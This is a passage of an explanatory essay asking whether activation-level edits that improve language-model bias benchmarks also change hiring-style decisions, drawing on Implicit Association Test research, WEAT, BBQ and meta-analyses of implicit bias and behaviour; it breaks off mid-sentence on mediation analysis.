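# Do internal interventions that improve bias benchmarks change how language models behave?

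## What is changed inside the model, and what counts as behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies use these models to answer questions, draft documents and sort job applications. The training text contains stereotypes held by the people who wrote it, so researchers have built bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of short test items, to measure how much a model reproduces those stereotypes. One way to lower the scores is to add an instruction telling the model to disregard race and sex. Another is to alter the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text.

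Suppose a research team takes the second approach and the benchmark score improves. An employer then gives the edited model résumés and asks whether to interview each applicant. The better score is some reason to hope that two applicants with the same record but different names will now get the same answer. The strength of that reason depends on how benchmark scores relate to decisions of this kind, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

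In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told language models to screen job candidates. They gave the models real résumés under names that signal race and gender, and asked for a yes or a no. They then neutralised the models' internal representations of race and gender and asked again. The task is close to real use, since recruitment platforms including LinkedIn and Indeed already run systems of this general type.

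Psychologists have argued over a similar gap since the late 1990s. Their best-known measure of bias, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), infers what a person associates with a group from how fast that person sorts words. Project Implicit, which offers the test online, accepts in *About the IAT* the common criticism that the test does not predict behaviour well. This debate is relevant to language models because one of the first bias tests for language technology is a deliberate copy of the IAT.

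### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates the list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the stack, the list for the word "engineer" in a résumé may therefore contain information about the name at the top of the page. These lists, one for each token at each layer, are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends by asking for a yes or a no, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" amount to the decision.

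Activations last only while the model is processing a text. The weights persist. They are the numbers that the model learned in training and uses to compute the activations. An internal intervention changes either the activations or the weights, and does not edit the prompt or the finished output.

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some concepts lie along a line in that space, which researchers call a direction. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found a direction for gender in an earlier technology that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. To find a direction in a current language model, researchers, including Karvonen and Marks, usually run texts about two groups through the model, average the activations for each group at a given layer, and subtract one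 average from the other.

Suppose a model's activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, and averaged (3, 1) for texts about men and (1, 1) for texts about women. The difference is (2, 0), so gender lies along the first axis only. An applicant whose activation is (2.6, 4) has a component of 2.6 along the gender direction, much closer to the men's average of 3 than to the women's average of 1. Steering would add to that component, erasure would remove it, and an affine edit would set it to a neutral value, usually the midpoint between the groups. Here the midpoint is 2, so the affine edit would change the activation to (2, 4), leaving the second number, which might represent years of experience, unchanged.

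In a real model, a direction found by comparing two averages reflects every difference between the two sets of texts. If the texts about men also mention engineering more often, the "gender" direction will partly encode engineering, and an edit along it will affect more than gender. This is one reason Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a synthetic dataset, built on 116 machine-written scenarios in which race and gender can vary while the rest of the text stays the same. They also wanted to know whether directions from artificial text would still work on real résumés.

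### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is based on the idea from experimental psychology that people respond faster when a mental task is easier. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Lane, Banaji and colleagues, 2007) traces this idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist F. C. Donders. The person taking the test uses two keys on a computer to sort words as quickly as possible. The version that measures whether someone links science with men has seven blocks.

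| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | science | arts |
| 2 | male | female |
| 3 and 4 | science or male | arts or female |
| 5 | arts | science |
| 6 and 7 | arts or male | science or female |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. The measurement comes from the other blocks, in which two categories share a key. If a person associates "physics" with "uncle", they should respond faster when both words require the left key, as in blocks 3 and 4, than when they require different keys, as in blocks 6 and 7. According to Lane and colleagues, 20 trials in each of blocks 3 and 6 and 40 in each of blocks 4 and 7 give good results. The first pairing tends to interfere with the second, so researchers vary the order between participants.

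Nobody asks the person for an opinion about women in science, and "implicit" need only refer to this indirectness. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend reading the word as "indirectly measured" and avoid claiming that the associations are unconscious.

The score, D, is the difference between a person's average response times in two blocks, divided by the standard deviation of their response times across both. If someone averages 700 milliseconds in block 3 and 850 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300, the result is 150 divided by 300, or 0.5. If blocks 4 and 7 give 0.3, D is the average of the two results, 0.4. That is close to the mean D of 0.37 that Lane and colleagues report across 299,298 gender and science tests taken by visitors to two public websites between 2000 and 2006. The scoring rules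 discard any response slower than ten seconds and exclude anyone who gives more than a tenth of their responses in under 300 milliseconds, since somebody that fast is probably just pressing keys.

Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50, across 58 studies, between people's IAT scores on two occasions. That is high enough for comparing groups but too low for judging an individual. They also warn that people tend to score further from zero on their first IAT than on later ones, even when nothing has happened in between. A study that tests people before and after training will therefore record an improvement that the training did not cause, unless it includes a control group that takes both tests without the training.

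### Its copy for word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to word embeddings. An embedding assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, or vector, which a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it. They used an embedding with 300 numbers per word, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A higher cosine corresponds to a quicker response in the IAT.

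The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say, science words and art words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (male words and female words). The association score of a single word w is its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

The effect size compares these scores between the two target sets:

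$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

In an invented example, "physics" has a mean cosine of 0.45 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, so its association score is 0.20. "Chemistry" scores 0.10, "poetry" −0.10 and "dance" 0.00. The science words then average 0.15 and the art words −0.05, a difference in means of 0.20. The mean of all four scores is 0.05, and they differ from it by 0.15, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.05. The squares of these differences sum to 0.05. Dividing by three, one less than the number of words, gives 0.0167, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.129. The effect size is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, 0.20 / 0.129, or about 1.55. Dividing by three follows the original practice, as the supplement to *On Measuring Social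 Biases in Sentence Encoders* explains. Dividing by four would give a standard deviation of 0.112 and an effect size of 1.79.

An effect size of 1.55 is large by the usual convention in psychology, where the threshold is 0.8, but this one comes from only four words. There are six ways to split four words into a first pair and a second pair, and the observed split is the most extreme of the six. A random split would therefore do as well one time in six, which is not statistically significant. WEAT reports this kind of probability alongside the effect size, and the two can support quite different conclusions.

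An edit could halve every stereotyped association in a model without changing the effect size. In the example, halving all four association scores reduces the difference in means to 0.10, but it also halves the standard deviation, so the effect size is still 1.55. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, regardless of how strong the associations are. An edit could also lower the effect size without bringing the two averages any closer, by adding scatter within each set.

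On real vectors, the test reproduced every human finding that Caliskan and colleagues tried. For science against arts, the word vectors gave an effect size of 1.24, compared with 1.47 in a laboratory IAT with 91 people. For flowers against insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes, the vectors gave 1.50 and the IAT gave 1.35. Caliskan and colleagues caution against comparing the human and WEAT effect sizes directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, so its effect size describes how words differ within a single set of vectors rather than how people differ from one another.

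The results of both tests also depend on the choice of items. Lane and colleagues describe an experiment in which the usual preference for White over Black people shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the examples shown were admired Black people and disliked White people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) lists sensitivity to the word lists among WEAT's known faults.

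### StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ

The original WEAT does not fit modern language models because a word has no single vector in them. The activation for "nurse" depends on the sentence around it. Later benchmarks mostly use the model's predictions. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes three benchmarks that recur in this literature.

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence says that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the second says the same of people who live in mansions. A model gets a worse score if it consistently assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

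Some StereoSet items give the model a sentence that mentions a member of some group, then measure the probability it assigns to a stereotyped next sentence. For example, an item might mention a new neighbour from Ethiopia and compare a next sentence about poverty with one about wealth.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, tests models with questions about short passages. For example, a passage mentions a girl and a boy but gives almost no information about either, and the question is which of them is better at maths. The passage doesn't support either choice, so a model that picks the boy is relying on a stereotype. Lum and colleagues note that Google tested its PaLM 2 models on BBQ and that Anthropic remarked on the improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2, so companies do discuss these scores publicly.

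### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Researchers have long sorted bias measures into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's representations or word probabilities apart from any application, and extrinsic ones, which come from results on a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give a hiring example: a system that classifies applicants is unfair if it wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. That gap in wrongful rejections is clearly an extrinsic measure, while WEAT is an intrinsic one. The boundary was easy to see with word embeddings because the embedding was separate from the hiring system built on it.

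Language models have blurred the boundary between intrinsic measures and tasks. Lum and colleagues illustrate this with a test that gives the model the words "Sailor is" and adds up the probabilities that the next word is male or female. Those probabilities look like an intrinsic measure because they are read directly from the model. But a researcher could also have the model complete the sentence thousands of times and count the male and female words, which looks like a task and, with enough completions, gives the same result. The use of "intrinsic" has also drifted. Some researchers apply it to any measure taken before fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular job, and by that rule even BBQ can count as intrinsic.

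A more practical problem with the old distinction is that an extrinsic test need not be realistic. BBQ is a task, since the model reads a passage and answers a question, but hardly anyone outside research would ask a model to guess which of two barely described children is good at maths. For the question about the employer, the distinction that matters is between test items and downstream behaviour, meaning what a model decides or writes when given a task that users actually set. Downstream behaviour includes screening a résumé, writing a letter of recommendation, and writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a plumber, which is the kind of text Lum and colleagues studied.

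Contrived tests can still be useful. An optician's chart resembles nothing that people normally read, but it predicts rather well who can read a road sign. Evidence is needed to establish whether BBQ or CrowS-Pairs similarly predicts how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The benchmark works" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

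It can mean that scores predict behaviour across models. To test this, a researcher records a benchmark score and a measure of downstream behaviour for each of several models, without editing any of them, and checks whether the models with better scores also behave better. An employer who chooses between two products by their published scores relies on this claim.

Or it can mean that an edit which lowers a model's score also changes that model's behaviour. Testing this requires running both the benchmark and the realistic task on the same model before and after the edit. Showing that scores predict behaviour across models is not enough. Careful training might give some models both good scores and even-handed decisions, so that the two are correlated across models, while an edit aimed at the benchmark changes only the score. Conversely, if a group of models all have nearly the same score,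 the score cannot predict differences in their behaviour, but an edit that removes gender information from one of them may still change both its score and its decisions.

The strongest claim is that the behaviour changed *because* the score did, meaning that the associations behind the score feed into the model's decisions, so weakening them changes the decisions. A fall in both the score and the gap between decisions about men and women is not enough to establish this, because an edit might damage the model so badly that it answers "No" to every applicant, which would make the gap exactly zero. Karvonen and Marks found in preliminary work that simply erasing the demographic directions left some models, such as Google's Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers, so they chose a gentler edit. Better evidence would come from edits that lower the score in different ways and by different amounts.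 If the decisions change with the associations whichever edit is used, that supports the causal claim.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT was first used to show that word vectors contain human-like associations, and that researchers later used it to predict bias. They counted 34 papers since January 2020 at the main conferences on language processing and on fairness that used WEAT or its version for sentences. Work on "debiasing" embeddings relied on the assumption that a lower score would mean less bias in the applications built on them, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had confirmed it.

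### How to test decisions

To learn whether a model's decisions depend on race or gender, researchers mostly use a matched-pair test, which compares the model's answers to two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership. Economists used the method before language models existed. In a study summarised by Caliskan and colleagues, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés and varied only the names. Applicants with names typical of White Americans were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than applicants with names typical of Black Americans. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, but a researcher can give a model both versions of every résumé, because the model has no memory of the first unless someone supplies it.

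Studies usually report bias as a gap in rates. If a model would invite 40 of 100 applicants to interview under one set of names and 34 under the other, the gap is 6 percentage points. This gap can hide changes in individual decisions. If changing the names turned ten rejections into invitations and ten invitations into rejections, the gap would be zero, even though the name decided the outcome for 20 of the 100 applicants. A careful study therefore also reports how often the decision flips.

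The choice of signal for group membership also needs care. Names are the common choice, but Karvonen and Marks also ran a version in which the résumés had no names and instead listed membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, indicated Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. They roughly matched the colleges for standing and region, but acknowledge that a college can still signal prestige or academic focus along with race. A matched pair isolates the effect of changing the signal, but doesn't establish what the signal conveys to the model.

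After an edit, researchers often want to report that no gap remains between the groups, or that decisions are the same as before. An ordinary significance test cannot show this. It tests whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero, and a small study will usually fail to rule that out even when there is a real difference. An equivalence test can provide the evidence they need. Researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest gap they would consider too small to matter, say 2 percentage points. They then test whether the data rule out anything larger. In the common form of the test, equivalence holds at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

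If changing the name alters the decision in about one pair in ten and the measured gap is 1 point, the 90% interval with 100 pairs runs from roughly −4 to +6 points. The gap is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the bias has gone, because the data are compatible with a gap three times the 2-point margin. With 4,200 pairs, the interval narrows to about 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the larger study has found a bias and shown that it is smaller than the margin. Whether that bias counts as small depends on the margin, which is a choice. For an employer who screens a hundred thousand applicants a year, half of them from the disadvantaged group, a 2-point gap could mean a difference of a thousand interviews.

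## Do implicit bias scores predict what people do?

For more than twenty years, psychologists have tested whether people with higher IAT scores treat the disadvantaged group worse. They usually give people an IAT, measure their behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical laboratory study, in which Amodio and Devine related race IAT scores to how far people sat from a Black person. Studies outside the laboratory are rarer. In one, Agerström and Rooth used Swedish human resources managers' scores on an IAT about body weight and performance to predict discrimination in hiring.

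A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.10 means that of every 100 people who score above average on the test, about 53 also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 by chance. At a correlation of 0.30, about 60 do.

### Three estimates, each lower than the last

The first large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) found an average correlation of 0.274 between scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and behaviour. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in the third paper of the series *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, combined 122 research reports covering 14,900 people. Self-report, or asking people about their attitudes, predicted behaviour better on average, at 0.361, but its results varied much more from study to study. In the 32 samples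 that measured behaviour between Black and White people, however, the IAT predicted significantly better than self-report, perhaps because people disguise their views on sensitive subjects.

The 0.274 also covers outcomes such as consumer choices, political preferences, drug use and close relationships, so it is not an estimate for discrimination alone. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) included only studies of race and ethnicity and found an average of 0.14, with 0.15 for race and 0.12 for ethnicity.

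The narrower scope explains part of the drop, and the method probably explains some of the rest. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues had averaged all the outcomes in a sample into one number, while Oswald and colleagues analysed 298 separate correlations from 86 samples. They also added newer studies and corrected errors they found in the earlier data. For race, they included outcomes that recorded only how people treated White targets, which the earlier review had left out. Including these lowered the average, because the race IAT correlated 0.15 with treatment of Black targets and −0.01 with treatment of White ones.

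Oswald and colleagues also separated the outcomes by type.

| Outcome | Number of correlations | Average correlation with the IAT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour towards another person, such as choosing a partner for a task | 11 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Judgements of people, such as rating academic ability | 138 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| Preferences about policies and candidates | 21 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
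| Subtle behaviour, such as posture | 96 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Response times in other tasks | 6 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Brain activity | 26 | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.73 |

The only sizeable figure is for brain activity, which Oswald and colleagues do not regard as behaviour, and it comes from just 447 people. The average for subtle behaviour is the lowest in the table, although according to a common theory automatic associations should show most clearly in things people do without thinking, such as leaning away from someone. IATs that measure liking correlated 0.16 with judgements of people, while those that measure stereotypes, which link a group with a trait, correlated only 0.03.

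Kurdi and colleagues then reviewed 217 reports with 36,071 participants and found an average correlation of 0.10. The reports covered gender, age, sexuality, religion and illness as well as race. The researchers included studies where there was little reason to expect a connection, such as one relating race attitudes to tobacco use, and say they did so to make the estimate conservative.

Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who co-wrote this review, are two of the test's leading proponents, while Oswald's team are among its best-known critics. The two sides still report similar averages for discrimination, 0.10 and 0.14, and disagree more about how to interpret them.

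Kurdi and colleagues consider the variation between studies more important than the average. They calculated that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32, and they found that it depended on method. The correlation averaged 0.37 in 13 studies with features such as a standard IAT, a behavioural measure that compared two groups, and a close match between test and behaviour, compared with 0.02 in six studies that lacked these features.

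There are reasons to doubt the 0.37. Kurdi and colleagues chose the group of 13 using features that had been associated with larger correlations in the same data. One feature was that the study presented the link between test and behaviour as its main subject, and they concede that some researchers may have given the link this prominence only after finding it. Another was the closeness of the match, which was associated with larger correlations when the raters knew the studies' results, but not reliably when a rater didn't. The individual studies were also small, with a median sample of 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43.

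### How measurement error weakens a correlation

The correlation between IAT scores and behavior is weak partly because both are measured imprecisely. A person's IAT score changes from one day to the next, and a single choice in a laboratory game is a poor guide to how that person usually behaves. This random error makes any real relation look weaker than it is.

The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the real differences in both bias and behaviour have a variance of 1, and random error adds another 1 to each measure. Both reliabilities are then 0.5. The errors are unrelated to each other, so they leave the covariance, the amount by which the two measures vary together, unchanged. But a correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and each of these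 has grown from 1 to √2. Their product has grown from 1 to 2, so the correlation is half what it would be with perfect measurement. In general:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{underlying}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{test}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.10 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.20 between the underlying quantities. That reliability is realistic for the IAT, since Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.50 between scores from two occasions. For the behavioural measure, 0.5 is a guess. Kurdi and colleagues complain that researchers had mostly improvised their behavioural measures and never established how reliable they were. If the behavioural measure's reliability were only 0.2, the same observed correlation would imply about 0.32.

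The correction estimates how closely bias and behaviour are related, which is useful for theory. It does not help predict what a particular person will do, because that person's score still contains the error. It also corrects only for random error. If some people are slower at switching between sorting rules, this may affect their IAT scores every time, and the consistency will count as reliability even though it has nothing to do with attitudes.

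### Larger samples

Researchers can now study this question with large samples. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) analysed data from 120,882 volunteers on the Project Implicit website. The study randomly assigned each volunteer to one of ten topics and one of four tests that infer attitudes from response times. Each volunteer also answered 25 questions about matters such as policies, contact with the group and how they expected to react when meeting its members, which gave 250 outcomes across the ten topics.

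The standard IAT had an average correlation of 0.079 with these outcomes. The single-category IAT, which shows examples of only one group (here the stigmatised one), had the highest average of the four tests, at 0.098. The other two averaged 0.062 and 0.028. Axt, Buttrick and Feng think the single-category test did better because associations with the dominant group have little to do with the outcomes and dilute the score. This fits the earlier finding that the race IAT was unrelated to how people treated White targets.

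The correlations varied widely by topic. The standard IAT correlated 0.21 with outcomes about sexuality and 0.12 with those about race, but only 0.02 for gender and careers and 0.01 for gender and science. The previous section lists the seven blocks of the gender and science test, which Caliskan and colleagues copied for word vectors. In people, scores on this test barely predict answers to related questions. Those answers were self-reports, so the study doesn't show whether the tests would better predict less deliberate behaviour.

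Critics and defenders of the test together designed a study, published in March 2026, that did measure behaviour. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) tested 2,114 White Americans. The research team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, two of Oswald's coauthors, and Jordan Axt, who works with Project Implicit. Participants took four indirect tests: the standard IAT, the single-category IAT and two others that infer attitudes from how a briefly shown face affects the response to what follows. They also answered direct questions about race and completed laboratory tasks that measure discrimination, including one that involved trusting a partner with money.

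Axt, Connor and colleagues corrected for measurement error with structural equation models, which estimate what several imprecise measures have in common and then relate these common factors to one another. The indirect tests correlated modestly with discrimination and explained about 2.5% of its variance beyond what self-report explained. Self-report explained about 45%. Both percentages describe what the behavioural tasks had in common after this correction, so neither measures how well anyone could predict a single choice.

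The raw figures are much lower. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on the Replication Index blog, lists the standard IAT's correlations with the four behavioural tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. These are far below 0.37, even though the study had at least two of the features that went with large correlations in the review by Kurdi and colleagues, a standard IAT and a main focus on the link with behaviour.

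The results gave some support to the theory that automatic associations matter more when people do not restrain them. The indirect tests predicted behaviour somewhat better among participants with weaker executive function (the ability to control one's responses) and among those less motivated to control prejudice. Axt, Connor and colleagues write that their results allow both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. They agree that the next step is to study organisations that hold people accountable for their decisions, a setting closer to most hiring than a laboratory game is.

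### Does the test add anything to asking people?

The IAT takes more effort than a questionnaire, so much of its value depends on whether it reveals something that people don't report. Reviews differ on this. For race and ethnicity, Oswald and colleagues found that self-report predicted behaviour about as poorly as the IAT, with an average correlation of 0.12. Kurdi and colleagues corrected for measurement error and found that each measure predicted a little that the other didn't, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for self-report. They had to estimate most of the reliabilities used in that correction, because only 20% of studies reported one for the IAT.

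Newer evidence suggests that explicit attitudes, the ones people report, predict behaviour better than implicit ones. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton, 2025, *Psychological Bulletin*) pooled 1,108 studies and entered both kinds of attitude into the same model. Each had a small effect on behaviour that the other did not account for, and the effect of explicit attitudes was larger. The relative size of the two effects changed little with how much conscious control people had over the behaviour or how much they might worry about how it looked to others. Results still varied widely between studies after the analysis accounted for such differences.

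One likely reason for the change is that researchers in the older studies asked poor questions about prejudice. Oswald and colleagues note that two earlier reviews had found correlations of 0.24 and 0.26 between self-reported prejudice and behaviour, about twice the figure in IAT studies. They found little sign that researchers had fitted their questions to the behaviour they were studying. Researchers studying trial verdicts might ask how warmly people felt towards a group, rather than whether they thought its members were prone to crime. The IAT's early advantage on race may therefore be partly due to poor self-report questions.

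Schimmack goes further and doubts that the indirect tests measure a separate kind of attitude. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, he reanalysed the data from the 2026 study. The "implicit" factor in the study's main model rested almost entirely on the standard and single-category IATs, which use nearly the same procedure. Scores on two such tests will agree partly because some people are good at that kind of task, but in the model, all of this agreement counted as attitude. The model's estimate of the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes was 0.41, which rose to about 0.74 when Schimmack assumed that the standard IAT was no more valid than one of the less similar tests.

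His figure also depends on an assumption, but he has some evidence for it, because the two tests predicted the behavioural tasks about equally well. The figure's confidence interval, 0.56 to 0.92, excludes 1, so even by his estimate the two kinds of attitude are not quite the same. The size of the IAT's separate contribution depends on how the analyst divides attitude from method, but it is small in every version of the analysis.

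### Can small effects add up?

Defenders reply that a small effect can do great harm if it recurs. Suppose a career has five promotion rounds, and 50% of men and 48% of women advance in each. A woman is then about 18% less likely than a man to pass all five. Replication Index quotes Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek, who argued in 2015 that statistically small effects of the IAT could have large effects on society.

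The arithmetic is correct as long as the gap is always in the same direction, but it is less clear what a correlation with IAT scores implies about the gap. Kurdi and colleagues imagine an equally qualified man and woman applying for each of the 5.7 million jobs open in the United States in March 2017. They calculate that a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would lead employers to hire 3.36 million men and 2.34 million women.

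A correlation between employers' bias scores and their hiring choices compares employers with one another, so it doesn't determine the overall gap between men and women. Suppose the half of employers with higher bias scores choose the man 55% of the time, and the other half choose him 45% of the time. The correlation between being in the higher-scoring half and choosing the man is 0.10, yet men and women each get 2.85 million of the 5.7 million jobs. If the higher-scoring half choose the man 60% of the time and the other half 50%, the correlation is still about 0.10, but men get 570,000 more jobs than women. Estimating such a gap requires data on the decisions themselves, such as the data from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

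The defenders still have a point that a correlation useless for judging one employer could matter a good deal for policy. In either case, the two halves differ by 10 percentage points, or 285,000 jobs. If the difference in bias caused the difference in hiring, and something could reduce the higher-scoring employers' bias to the level of the rest, that many decisions would change.

The argument therefore depends on causation, which none of these correlations can establish. An employer's upbringing or politics might shape both the IAT score and the hiring decisions, in which case changing the score alone would not change the decisions. Studies of whole regions have the same problem, though they tend to find stronger correlations because averaging over many people removes much of the random error. Kurdi and colleagues cite evidence that American police use more lethal force against Black people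 in areas where average race bias scores are higher, but these areas may also differ in policing, crime and history of segregation.

Bertram Gawronski (2019) argues that criticism of implicit measures doesn't justify dismissing implicit bias as irrelevant to discrimination. The correlations are compatible with his view, since a crude test can correlate weakly with behaviour even when what it measures does influence behaviour. Showing that influence would require experiments that change people's associations and then measure their behaviour.

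## Does lowering people's implicit bias scores change what they do?

Psychologists can lower IAT scores in about five minutes. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) held a contest to reduce the implicit preference for White over Black people. Research teams submitted 17 interventions and could revise them between studies. The winner would be the intervention that brought the average IAT score closest to zero and that most people could finish within five minutes. The organisers ran four studies with 17,021 non-Black online volunteers and found that eight of the 17 interventions reduced the implicit preference.

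The most effective intervention was a story told in the second person, in which a White man attacks the reader and a Black man rescues them. Participants then learned that the next task, the IAT, was supposed to affirm links between White and bad and between Black and good, and they had to keep the story in mind while taking it. After the first study, the team made the story longer and more violent, and its effect doubled from 0.24 to 0.48 standard deviations. In the fourth study, people who read the story averaged 0.16 on the IAT, compared with 0.42 for people who read nothing.

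The second most effective intervention was a simulated game of dodgeball. Participants' teammates were all Black and protected them from being knocked out, while their opponents were all White and cheated. At the end, participants resolved to think "good" with Black and "bad" with White, and to remember how each side had treated them. Across three studies, the intervention lowered scores by 0.45 standard deviations. Asking people to imagine a Black person's thoughts and feelings had no measurable effect, nor did most appeals to equality.

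Both leading interventions told people what to think about during the IAT, so it is hard to know whether they changed associations or only how people took the test. One group in the contest received instructions for faking the IAT by slowing down on some pairings and speeding up on others. In the fourth study, this group's average score was 0.15, almost the same as that of the people who had read the story. The organisers didn't measure behaviour, and no intervention consistently changed people's reported racial preferences.

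### A few days later

In a second paper under the same title, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested how long the effects lasted for the eight successful interventions and the faking instructions. The two studies together had 6,321 participants, all students, who took another IAT on average about three days later in the first study and two days later in the second. The average scores below come from the second study, which was larger.

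| Group | Before | Straight after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Story of attack and rescue | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Dodgeball game | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Instructions for faking | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

In the two studies combined, all nine interventions lowered scores immediately, but none had a statistically significant effect at follow-up by the strict threshold the researchers had set. Scores fell by 0.10 even without an intervention, probably because people had taken the test before. This drop accounts for two thirds of the story group's lasting fall of 0.15.

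A small effect may have remained at follow-up, even though none was detected. The combined estimates ranged from −0.02 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the widest confidence interval reached 0.24. Every interval excluded the size of the immediate effect, so at least some of the change had gone. The story lost most of its effect, which was 0.52 immediately, while the interval at follow-up reached only 0.18. Eight of the nine estimates leaned towards lower bias, but this is weak evidence of a lasting effect because every group was compared with the same control group. If that group happened to score a little high, all nine estimates would lean the same way.

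Students who came back sooner showed no more lasting change than those who came back later, which suggests that the effects had largely faded within a day or so. Participants in the first study also answered two yes-or-no questions about affirmative action, and the interventions made no difference to their answers.

### What 492 studies found

The contest tested brief interventions on one topic. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Nearly two thirds of the samples concerned relations between groups, and the rest covered topics such as drinking, dieting and phobias. All the studies were randomised experiments, so they can test for causation, unlike the correlations between the IAT and behaviour.

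These experiments tested many procedures, often against different alternatives. Forscher and colleagues therefore used a network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons. Suppose procedure A lowers scores by 0.30 more than doing nothing in some studies, and procedure B lowers them by 0.10 more than doing nothing in others. We can then estimate that A lowers scores by 0.20 more than B, even if no study compared the two directly. This works only if a procedure has much the same effect whatever researchers compare it with, and a statistical check found no clear violation of this assumption.

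Giving people a goal of responding without bias lowered scores by 0.29 standard deviations. Weakening the association lowered them by 0.23, whether directly (for example, by showing admired Black people and despised White people) or indirectly (for example, by having participants take a Black person's perspective). Even these modest figures are probably too high, because results that were not statistically significant appeared only about 0.37 times as often as they should have, which suggests that some went unreported.

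The effects on behaviour were smaller still. Procedures that directly weakened associations reduced biased behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.20). No other procedure for reducing bias had a significant effect on behaviour. The largest effect came from threatening people, for example by making them expect to give a speech to a panel of judges. Threat hardly changed implicit scores (0.05) but increased biased behaviour by 0.39, though that estimate comes from just six procedures.

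Very little of this research was designed to test whether behaviour changes. Only 94 samples included a behavioural task, and these tasks could include intentions and hypothetical choices, such as whether to join an imaginary game of beer pong. Only 38 samples followed people beyond a single session, and only 17 used a procedure that took more than one session. About four fifths of the samples consisted entirely of university students.

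### Did behaviour change because the score did?

An intervention can change both a score and behaviour without the first change causing the second. A training day might weaken managers' associations and also make them worry about complaints, and the worry alone might change whom they hire. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular step, here the implicit score. It multiplies two numbers:

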